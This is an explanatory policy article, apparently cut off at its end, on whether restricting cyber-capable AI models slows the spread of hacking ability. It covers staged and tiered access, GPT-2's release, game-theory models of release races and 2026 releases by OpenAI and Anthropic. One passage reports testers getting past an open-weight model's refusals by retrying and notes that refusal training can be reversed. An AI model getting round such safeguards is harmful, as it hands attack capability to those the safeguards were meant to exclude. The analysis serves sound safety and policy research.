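# Capability-release races: does restricting powerful AI models slow the spread of dual-use capabilities?

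## What do staged, tiered and uniform access mean?

In a capability-release race, each AI developer releases a dangerous capability more widely, or with weaker safeguards, because it expects other developers to do so. This can become a race to the bottom, in which access limits and safeguards erode while the capability in circulation rises. The richest evidence comes from computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that a new model from the US developer Anthropic could find and attack unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. Its competitor OpenAI has its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Whether such limits slow the spread of hacking ability depends partly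 on what a developer limits, for whom and for how long.

Hacking ability is dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves attack and defence. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of leading AI companies, gives the basic example. Someone who finds a weakness in a program can either break in through it or repair it. Training a model to do only one of these looks difficult. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, did not set out to teach the model to attack software, but the same general improvements in coding and reasoning made it better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them.

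### One flaw, from discovery to installed patch

Suppose several hundred email programs open calendar invitations with a free piece of code called CalRead. CalRead sets aside memory for an event title of 256 characters but never checks that the title fits. This is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker might be able to use. An exploit is a working attack that uses the vulnerability. Here it would be an invitation with an overlong title, arranged so that the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory and make the recipient's computer run the sender's commands.

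A security researcher notices the mistake on 1 March. At this point it is a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before any fix exists, usually because the developers do not know about it. The researcher writes privately to CalRead's two volunteer maintainers and agrees to keep the details quiet until they fix the code or a deadline passes. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days plus a further 45. On 20 April the maintainers publish a patch, a few new lines that check the length of the title.

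CalRead's flaw is now an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known but still open wherever nobody has installed the patch. The patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A hospital whose email program contains CalRead installs the update on 9 June, fifty days after the patch was released, and remains exposed until then.

Developers who restrict a model hope to give approved defenders a head start, the time before attackers obtain a comparable capability. For the hospital to benefit, the head start must also be long enough for a patch to be released and installed. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them. It had no count of the users who had installed those patches.

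### Three kinds of hacking test

Claims about what a model can do in this field rest mostly on three kinds of test.

- **Single hacking exercises**, often called capture-the-flag tasks, set a model one problem in a sealed environment, such as breaking a weak cipher or finding the hole in a website. The 70 tasks behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, run from problems for technical non-experts to problems that call for ten or more years' experience.
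- **Exploit-writing benchmarks** hand the model a known flaw and grade how far it gets towards a working attack. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides that path into 16 checkpoints, using already disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser.
- **Cyber ranges** are simulated networks that a model must attack in many consecutive steps. "The Last Ones", the range that UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used in a joint British and American evaluation, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

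All three tests somewhat overstate a model's ability. A capture-the-flag task gives the model a goal that a real intruder would have to work out, and models may have seen published solutions in training. "The Last Ones" has a deliberate route to the target, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score is evidence about a model's ability to attack small, weakly defended networks. None of the three directly measures offensive uplift, the increase in what an attacker can do compared with using the next best tools available. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials that measure uplift by comparing people who use the model with people who use a search engine or other existing tools. These trials need human participants, so they are far harder to repeat for each new model than an automatically graded test.

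### Open-weight and closed models

Users can reach a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run or modify the model on their own machines.

The difference determines which safeguards are possible. Some safeguards are built into the model, mainly by training it to refuse harmful requests. Others operate around the model, including filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account. The developer of a closed model can use both kinds, ban users, fix a safeguard after someone bypasses it, and withdraw the model altogether. Outsiders can still probe a hosted service for ways past its filters, so a closed model is not completely secure.

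Once a developer makes a model's weights public, it permanently loses the controls around the model. Refusal training remains, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times, without needing to reverse the training.

Open weights also have advantages. An organisation can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a narrow job and rely on it not to change. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind comparable closed ones in cyber capability.

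### Forms of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranges forms of model release on a scale from fully closed, where the model stays within the organization that developed it, to fully open, where anyone can copy it, with several forms in between. Solaiman observes that more open release makes outside research easier and misuse harder to control.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer can still control |
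|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Everything |
| Hosted service | A chat window or similar interface | Who uses it, filters, monitoring, withdrawal |
| Programming interface (API) | A connection through which their own software can call the model | The same, including how fast each customer may use it |
| Downloadable weights | A copy to run and modify | Licence terms, but little that it can enforce technically |
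| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | As with downloadable weights |

Each form of access short of full openness can also be either public or gated, which means that the developer selects the users. Downloadable weights can leak even when access is gated, because a researcher can pass the file to a colleague without the developer knowing. In 2022, Stability AI, which makes image generators, planned to host its Stable Diffusion model before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

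Solaiman's scale has a sixth entry, staged release, between fully closed and hosted. It fits awkwardly there because it describes timing, and a staged release can end at any point on the scale. It is easier to treat the form of release and the distribution of access as separate choices. Under uniform access, everyone gets the same model with the same capabilities at the same time. Under staged release, access widens over time, usually from a small approved group to the public. Under tiered access, different users get different levels of capability at the same time, depending on who they are, what they want to use the model for, or how much they are trusted.

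A developer that gives a model to fifty software companies in April and to everybody in July has staged its release. If, from July, the developer also lets verified security researchers request exploits that the model refuses to write for other users, access is also tiered. A public chatbot with the same filters for every account offers uniform access, even if the model's weights are not public. Access remains somewhat unequal even when the weights are free, because a large model needs hardware that most people do not own.

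### GPT-2 and the first staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company declined to publish the full model, citing uses such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It released a version with 124 million parameters (given as 117 million in the announcement), about 8% of the full size. The next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking media attention.

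MIT Technology Review later pointed out that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. A 774-million-parameter version followed in August. OpenAI completed the staged release on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement, by publishing the largest model's weights (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019).

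OpenAI took other developers' behaviour into account in these decisions from the start. In February it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to keep their number small for a while. In May it defended releasing the 355-million-parameter model partly by arguing that many groups could already train something similar. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. But Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington kept their large models private, and AI21 Labs released only a model equal in size to those already public. OpenAI concluded that coordination is "difficult, but possible". By November others had published larger models, but OpenAI kept to its timetable because it wanted a complete test case.

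Partner institutions did research between releases. At Cornell University, readers gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version, and the small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could turn GPT-2 into a generator of extremist propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is hard to interpret. The company could not monitor what people did with downloaded copies, and it would have seen much the same result whether the delay had prevented harm or had never been necessary.

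OpenAI learned more from GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which it offered only through an API from 2020. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, and that misuse often took other forms than those it had feared most. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation by capping the length of outputs, but this had little effect on violations. It also encountered spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. A developer that hosts its model can correct such a misjudgment. If GPT-3's weights had been public, OpenAI would have had few ways to notice its error and could not have withdrawn the model.

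### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the hosted arrangement "structured access" and gave a rationale for it. Under structured access, a user interacts with an AI system at arm's length, subject to two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and which capabilities they can use. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from getting around the use controls by altering or rebuilding the system.

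A trained model is both a file and a tool. A developer that shares the file has to decide how much information to give away, and Shevlane thinks no amount is right for dual-use technology, because users learn either too little to do anything or enough to do everything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so users got no output unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the full chatbot. A developer that lets people use the tool without giving them the file can limit what they do with it and revoke their access later.

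Critics object that structured access concentrates power in whoever controls it. Shevlane replies that regulators or other outside bodies could make the access decisions, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulating bodies oversee tiers based on the user's purpose. It also notes that staged release and structured access are both decisions a developer makes about its own interface. Neither gives the developer control over substitutes, which are other models or systems good enough for the same task.

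### Choosing which defenders get more

*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that developers put too much effort into blocking misuse and too little into getting capabilities to the people who protect systems. It sets out three approaches to access, which become more restrictive as the capability becomes more dangerous.

Promote Access suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer releases them openly or encourages defenders to adopt them, for instance through early access or financial incentives. Manage Access is for medium-risk capabilities and relies on vetting and tiers. In the institute's illustration, makers of operating systems and security products get the full model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and independent researchers can use it to write a demonstration exploit but not a detailed plan of attack on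 a named target, and everyone else gets the model with ordinary safeguards. Deny by Default covers capabilities that would give a criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get access, though others may still benefit indirectly. In one scheme, the operator, perhaps a government, keeps the model to itself and runs mock attacks for organisations that want their defences tested.

The choice between the approaches depends mostly on the model's capability. IAPS scores each area of capability from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state) and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The next factors are the developer's goal, whether the defender can use the model securely, and how much depends on that defender. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals ranks above a single clinic.

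IAPS acknowledges that restriction can backfire. Attackers may steal a model or build their own, leaving defenders without a capability already in use against them. The poorest defenders, such as schools and water utilities, are the most likely to go without it. IAPS also says that a developer may prefer Promote Access if open models already match its own. Wider release after a competitor catches up can therefore be a deliberate choice to help defenders, though an observer looking only at the release dates could mistake it for a failure of restraint.

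### Uniform access as cause and as result

The claim that uniform access causes a race is easily confused with the claim that it results from one. In the first, a developer that must give every user the same model on the same day cannot serve trusted defenders first, so it competes by releasing its strongest capabilities to everyone. In the second, developers begin with limits but drop them one after another as users leave for less restricted models. Tiered access prevents the race if uniform access is the cause. If uniform access is the result, competition pushes developers to abandon their tiers, so introducing them may only delay uniform access.

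According to the circumvention argument, people who can get around limits will force developers to abandon them, resulting in uniform access. Uniform access alone would not prove this. Anyone could download the full GPT-2 by November 2019, but OpenAI had planned for its staged release to end that way. Evidence of a race has to show that a developer widened access or weakened safeguards because it expected others to do so. OpenAI's May 2019 remark about what other groups could already train comes fairly close to such evidence. Its decision to keep to its timetable after others had published larger models is evidence against a race.

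Developers could also race without moving to uniform access, by keeping their tiers but approving almost anyone who applies or loosening what the public tier allows. Equal access is also different from low protection, even if the two often occur together. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that release narrows the gap between well-resourced and constrained actors and also raises the total capability in circulation. Which effect matters more depends on who was previously shut out and what they do with access.

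## Why would circumvention push developers and users toward the strongest models?

The circumvention argument has five steps:

1. A restricted capability soon circulates anyway, because someone leaks it or another developer matches it.
2. Users whom one provider refuses switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.
3. Users whose opponents have strong tools need tools at least as strong.
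4. A developer that holds back therefore loses customers and prevents little harm.
5. So each developer releases more widely, or with weaker safeguards, than it would if it expected the others to hold back.

Several commentators on Anthropic's Mythos Preview largely assumed the opening claim. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argued that restriction "only buys time", since OpenAI and Google would probably build similar models and Chinese companies had repeatedly matched American ones within months. The security news site CyberScoop called access controls a temporary solution for the same reason. The law and national security site Lawfare interpreted a call to action from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as showing that the alliance believes nobody can now keep offensive AI capabilities from malicious actors.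 Lawfare agreed with that view.

The claims about users come mostly from people who defend networks. In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security group Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive models hamper security teams during incidents while their adversaries work without constraints. Cisco sells security products, so this is partly a vendor's complaint. Just Security applies the same reasoning to governments, arguing that if they do not defend their systems with the most powerful models, someone else will soon use similar models to attack them.

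Users would want the *strongest* model only because of this competition between opponents. Without it, a user who has been turned away needs just an adequate substitute. The volunteers who maintain CalRead, the imaginary calendar code from the previous section, could find their missing length check with a fairly modest model. They have reason to want a better one only if attackers have a model that finds flaws theirs misses.

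The pressure to use the strongest models may also be greater for defenders than for attackers. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes by traditional means, so it gains less from AI than the defenders who keep losing to it. If Saxe is right, much of the demand for the strongest models comes from defenders, and a developer can serve them through tiered access without opening the model to everyone.

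The claims about leakage, switching and users' needs are empirical, and they could be true for hacking but false in some other field. The claim that a cautious developer loses customers is also empirical. How much harm that developer prevents is harder to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The final step is a prediction about how developers weigh lost customers against prevented harm, and whether it follows depends on how large each is.

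### One developer's decision

A small game shows which values matter. It is an illustration, and every number in it is invented.

Suppose unrestricted release of a model causes harm of 100. The developer bears 10% of that harm no matter who lets the capability out, because attackers target its customers and governments restrict the whole industry. Holding the model back costs the developer 4 in lost revenue. Let *p* be the chance that the capability circulates anyway.

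If the developer releases the model, it bears a loss of 10. If it holds back, it loses 4 in revenue and can still expect to bear 10*p*. Restraint therefore saves it 10(1 − *p*) and costs it 4, so restraint pays only while

10(1 − *p*) > 4, which means *p* < 0.6.

At *p* = 0.6 the developer is indifferent, but release still adds 40 to society's expected harm, because in four cases out of ten the capability would otherwise have stayed contained. The developer bears 4 of this harm and other people bear 36. If the developer's revenue is the only benefit of release, restraint is better for society until *p* reaches 0.96. Between 0.6 and 0.96, the developer gains by releasing, but everyone else loses more than it gains.

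The gap between the two thresholds comes from the 10% share. Commey writes a private developer's objective in the same way, as profit minus the fraction of the harm that the developer bears. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in a model of how fast laboratories choose to develop AI. Each of *N* laboratories bears one *N*th of the hazard that its speed adds, so they go faster than they would if they chose a common speed to maximise their total payoff. In that model, they also go faster because a laboratory that speeds up takes some of the others' chances of winning.

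Saxe would object to the figure of 100. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they ship it. If wide access helps them enough, release does society no net harm, even when a developer releases because its rivals will. The game applies only to capabilities whose wide release does more harm than good.

### Two developers watching each other

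*p* depends partly on what the rival does. Suppose *p* is 0.3 if the rival holds back and 0.8 if the rival releases. It stays below 1 because the rival's model may not do everything the withheld one can. Suppose too that the revenue at stake comes from customers who switch from a developer that holds back to one that releases, so neither developer gains any if both do the same thing. The table shows the result for one developer, first with 4 at stake and then with 8.

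| Choices | Result with 4 at stake | Result with 8 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −3 | −3 |
| It releases, the rival holds back | −6 | −2 |
| It holds back, the rival releases | −12 | −16 |
| Both release | −10 | −10 |

With 4 at stake, each developer does best by copying the other. Restraint gives up 4 either way, but it avoids a loss of 7 if the rival holds back and only 2 if the rival releases. "Both hold back" and "both release" are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning neither developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game.

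Both developers prefer −3 to −10, but neither can be sure the other will hold back. Holding back leaves a developer 3 better off than releasing if the rival also holds back, and 2 worse off if the rival releases. It therefore has the higher expected payoff if the developer thinks the rival has more than a 40% chance of holding back. A rumour that lowers this estimate from 50% to 30% could start a race between two companies that would both rather avoid one.

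With 8 at stake, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by releasing, whether its rival holds back (−2 against −3) or releases (−10 against −16), so both release and both end up at −10. Assurance that the rival will hold back does not help, because a developer that knew this would still gain by releasing and taking the rival's customers. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies this model to competition over AI that can do most of what people can.

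How to stop a race depends on which game the developers are playing. In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, credible evidence about a rival's plans may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines or by making release less profitable. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, observe that every adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but only some of those that solve the stag hunt also solve the prisoner's dilemma.

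They add that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, because each side can reward or punish the other in later rounds. AI companies release models repeatedly, but nobody can recall open weights, so if one developer publishes them, a competitor can retaliate only after the damage is done.

### What formal models of AI races found

The best-known race model is about building AI and doesn't include release. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands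 for enmity. When µ is small, a team can raise its score more by reducing safety than it could through higher capability.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The same cut adds a risk of ε in the one case out of *n* in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

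*s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1.

With µ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution.

Information about capabilities unexpectedly increases the risk of disaster. In the two-team case with µ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams know their own capabilities, and it is also 67% when all capabilities are public. Under public information, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so the leader takes few precautions when a competitor is close and can take all of them when its lead is long.

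This supports one part of the circumvention argument, that a shrinking lead puts pressure on safeguards. It also suggests that publishing measurements of how close rivals are could add to the pressure. But in this model a single winner takes everything, and the disaster comes from the winner's own AI. The model includes no substitutes, so it doesn't support the claim that leakage makes restraint pointless. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* argues that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition, and that the winner may then be unable to use any safety method that causes delay.

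Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, make the weaker assumption that coming first is worth more than coming second. They accept that even this may not hold, because late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. As a worst case, they assume that companies care only about profit, but they warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

They use a general two-player payoff table to derive five conditions that favour cooperation. In the game above with 4 at stake, restraint becomes more likely if each developer is more confident that the other will hold back. It also becomes more likely if the payoff is higher than −3 when both hold back, higher than −12 for a developer that holds back alone, lower than −6 for one that releases alone, or lower than −10 when both release. Trust and distrust can each reinforce themselves, because a company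 that visibly loses trust in another gives the other a reason to distrust it in return.

Drug companies also profit from speed, yet they do not compete by abandoning safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies pay for unsafe products, so even a race to the bottom would end at a level of safety most people accept. Their analysis treats cooperation as a yes-or-no choice that everybody can observe, which they acknowledge is a weakness. A developer that loosens its filters a little may not think of itself as defecting, and its rivals may not notice or may overreact.

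#### Openness as a way to catch up

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) addresses release decisions more directly, since its players are developers who choose whether to open their models. A developer that opens its model benefits from outside bug fixes and improvements, and can recruit more easily. Its competitors also benefit, because they can study and build on its work. Each developer wants to maximise the gap between itself and its best-placed competitor, so it opens its model only if it gains more than that competitor does.

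Suppose three developers have capability scores of 10, 9 and 4, and any developer that opens its model gains 2 points from outside help. If the developer in last place opens its model, the others learn little from it, say 1 point each. It moves to 6 and the leader to 11, so opening narrows the gap between them from 6 to 5. If the leader opens its model, the others learn a lot, say 3 points each. The leader and the developer in second place would then both be at 12, so the leader keeps its model closed to protect its lead.

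In the formal model, developers who are behind therefore open their AI models regardless of what others will release. This complicates the evidence for a race, because a trailing company that publishes its weights may be doing so to catch up. If so, the release would not be part of a capability-release race, though it would still supply substitutes and raise *p* for the leader. The formal model also gives little reason to expect one release to set off others, since one developer's decision to open affects another's only when it changes who the best-placed competitor is. Its payoffs do not include misuse, and it measures social welfare by total scientific progress, so it cannot be used to judge whether openness is dangerous.

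*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a commercial reason for a leading firm to release its model openly. In its numerical example, a firm opens its model when its lead over the alternative is modest and keeps it closed when the lead exceeds a threshold. If that pattern holds generally, a company whose competitors catch up might publish its weights even if it never considered the risk of leaks.

#### Do people behave like this?

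*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs and chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved them one step forward. Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it added to their private risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

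The researchers had predicted that higher risk would make people more cautious, but caution did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's previous move. The estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe play, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

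People who copy their opponent's last move are behaving much as the assurance game predicts, and participants were also more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent played Safe. The finding is exploratory, though, and the setting differs from a release decision because participants risked only their own winnings, while most of the harm from a released hacking tool falls on other people.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that firms can end up either pausing or racing. It models two firms, each of which may worry that if it slows down, the other will press ahead. When neither firm is ahead, both pause if their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, and race otherwise. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patience all favour pausing. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as capabilities can,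 so the firms still need to trust each other.

### "Someone else will release it"

Inferring from leakage that restraint prevents little harm relies on a replaceability argument. If another developer would release the same thing anyway, then releasing it adds nothing. Taken literally, this requires *p*, the probability of that other release, to be 1. Commentators who call restriction temporary have usually shown only that *p* is high or rising.

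The argument is also circular when the "someone else" is a company reasoning in the same way. In the game with 4 at stake, each developer faces a *p* of 0.8 only because the other releases. Each could correctly say that the other's release makes its own restraint pointless, but both would have held back if each had expected the other to do so. The argument is much stronger when some third developer will release regardless of what the leaders do. That developer could plausibly be a trailing company that opens its models to catch up, as Mladenovic and colleagues describe.

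Even then, a leader that restricts access to its model slows the arrival of a substitute by making distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and according to Just Security, Chinese companies have kept pace partly this way. Other developers also do not always release what they build. For example, some groups kept their large GPT-2-style models private.

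What the other developer releases also matters. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute for another at finding flaws without being able to carry out an intrusion by itself. Similarly, a rival that offers a comparable model through a monitored service releases something different from a rival that publishes the weights.

#### Delay

Restraint can be worthwhile even if the capability is certain to spread. Suppose the harm of 100 would build up evenly over ten months, after which defenders will have patched enough to stop it, and a rival will match the capability after five months. A developer that holds back prevents the first five months' harm, which is 50. It would have borne 5 of that itself, which is more than the 4 it loses by holding back. If the rival needs only three months, holding back still prevents 30 of harm, but the developer's share of that is only 3, so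 it would be better off releasing.

The example assumes that defenders use the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in a game where a laboratory chooses when to release a model, and attackers and defenders then respond. The defender's welfare depends on the gap between its capability and the attacker's. A gap exists only while the defender has the new model and the attacker does not, so neither immediate public release nor withholding the model from everyone creates one.

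#### Less capable attackers

A single value of *p* leaves out large differences between attackers. A state agency may be able to steal a model, build one or buy access through an intermediary. A person with little skill and no money may have no route other than public release, which in that case supplies nearly the whole capability, as Commey shows. Suppose that 30 of the 100 units of harm would come from well-resourced groups with a *p* of 0.9, and 70 from less capable attackers with a *p* of 0.3. The average, weighted by harm, is 0.48, which is low enough for restraint to be worthwhile. An analyst who considered only foreign intelligence services would have set *p* at 0.9 and concluded that restraint was useless.

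Nobody knows the real split. Skilled criminals also sell tools to unskilled ones, so a good open-weight model inside a ready-made harness (software that gives the model tools and checks its results) could quickly raise *p* for both groups. Saxe objects instead that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams watch for abuse and block the abusers. On this view, the most capable closed models should be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse. That policy would widen access while keeping some of the safeguards, so it would not be a full race to the bottom.

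#### Reputation and liability

Customers, courts and regulators may hold a developer responsible for attacks carried out with its model, regardless of what a competitor would have done the following month. The game so far leaves this out, because in it the developer suffers equally whether its own model or a rival's does the damage.

Suppose that 3 of the developer's 10 units of loss are blame of this kind and the other 7 are losses it shares with the rest of the industry. Restraint then saves it 7(1 − *p*) + 3 units. If the rival releases and *p* is 0.8, that is 4.4 units, which is still more than the 4 units it loses by holding back. "Both release" is no longer an equilibrium, because each developer would rather hold back. If all 10 units were blame, *p* would drop out of the calculation and the replaceability argument would have no effect on the developer.

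Askell and colleagues list reputation and liability among the forces that reward responsible development, but they also explain that both may be weak for AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, many of the victims are not customers, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Hacking tools pose a further problem because an exploit does not usually show which model wrote it. Each developer can deny responsibility more easily as more models of similar strength become available.

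#### The cost of holding back

Developers may also lose less by restricting access than the argument implies. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income and gives it data about how people use the model, so some companies would restrict access even if it did nothing for security. But a developer may instead publish its weights to undercut a competitor's product or establish a technical standard, while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

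Whether a developer holds back depends largely on how precisely it can restrict its model. If it withholds a general-purpose model entirely, it loses the revenue from everyone who wanted the model for something other than hacking. Under tiered access, it can sell the model widely and refuse only the most dangerous requests from unverified users, so it loses fewer customers. If this reduces the cost of restraint in the game from 4 to 1, restraint is the better choice until *p* reaches 0.9, and the developer would hold back even after its rival had released.

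## How have developers released their most cyber-capable models?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both used tiered access to control who could use their models' hacking abilities. At first, OpenAI sold its models to everyone and relaxed the refusals for security workers who proved their identity, while Anthropic gave its strongest model to only about 50 organisations. By the autumn, the two arrangements looked much alike.

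The table lists the main releases up to early December. Its last column separates a model's general abilities from its hacking ability, because both companies have released the general abilities to the public but withheld most of the hacking ability.

| Date and model | Who got it first | What others did not get | Stated reason | When the public got something comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February: GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Ordinary customers, with fewer refusals for verified defenders | Answers to high-risk hacking requests, which go to an older model | OpenAI's first High rating for cyber risk | Same day, apart from those requests |
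| 7 April: Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Twelve launch partners and over 40 other organisations | The whole model | Strong exploit-writing and no adequate safeguards | General abilities on 9 June; hacking ability not by December |
| 14 April: GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | A version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less | A permissive model needs tighter control of its users | GPT-5.4 was already public; the permissive version not by December |
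| 7 May: GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | A smaller group of highly verified defenders | A permissive version of GPT-5.5 | As for GPT-5.4-Cyber | Permissive version not by December |
| 9 June: Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Project Glasswing members | Hacking ability and most biology | Risk of helping attackers | General abilities the same day, as Fable 5; hacking ability not by December |
| August: GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | Approved customers in the Daybreak Red tier | A model trained to find flaws and write exploits | Risks of misuse and of the model misbehaving | Not by December |
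| 1 September: Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Vetted partners | As for Mythos 5 | As for Mythos 5 | General abilities the same day, as Fable 5.1 |
| 1 September, announcement only: Astra (OpenAI) | A small group of testers, including the US government | The strongest hacking features | OpenAI's first Critical rating | General version by late October; hacking features not by December |
| 5 November: GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Selected Daybreak Red customers | A security-tuned version of Astra | Critical rating | Not by December |
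| November: Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | Vetted organisations | As for Mythos 5 | As for Mythos 5 | General abilities, as Fable 5.2 |

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity on its Preparedness Framework, an internal scale of dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could automate a whole cyberattack, and that the company described its safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers check for signs of hacking and send high-risk requests to the older GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking.

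Such classifiers also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in "my code", a request that looks the same whether the user owns the code or plans to attack it. OpenAI therefore refuses fewer requests from users who pass an automated identity check, and teams that need a still more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also expected other companies, including open-weight developers, to offer capable hacking models widely before long, and wanted defenders to have its own models before then.

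On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for security work. It refuses fewer requests and can look for flaws in a compiled program without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) objects to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and favours objective criteria that software could apply. OpenAI was more cautious about customers who reach the model through another company's platform or who want no record kept of their requests, because it cannot see what they are doing.

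GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, giving OpenAI three levels of access, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI models. The public got standard restrictions, verified defenders got looser filters, and a smaller group got the Cyber model. OpenAI still blocked some requests from approved users, such as requests to steal passwords, deploy malware or break into systems without permission. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* adds that approved users needed phishing-resistant logins from 1 June, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

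### Project Glasswing

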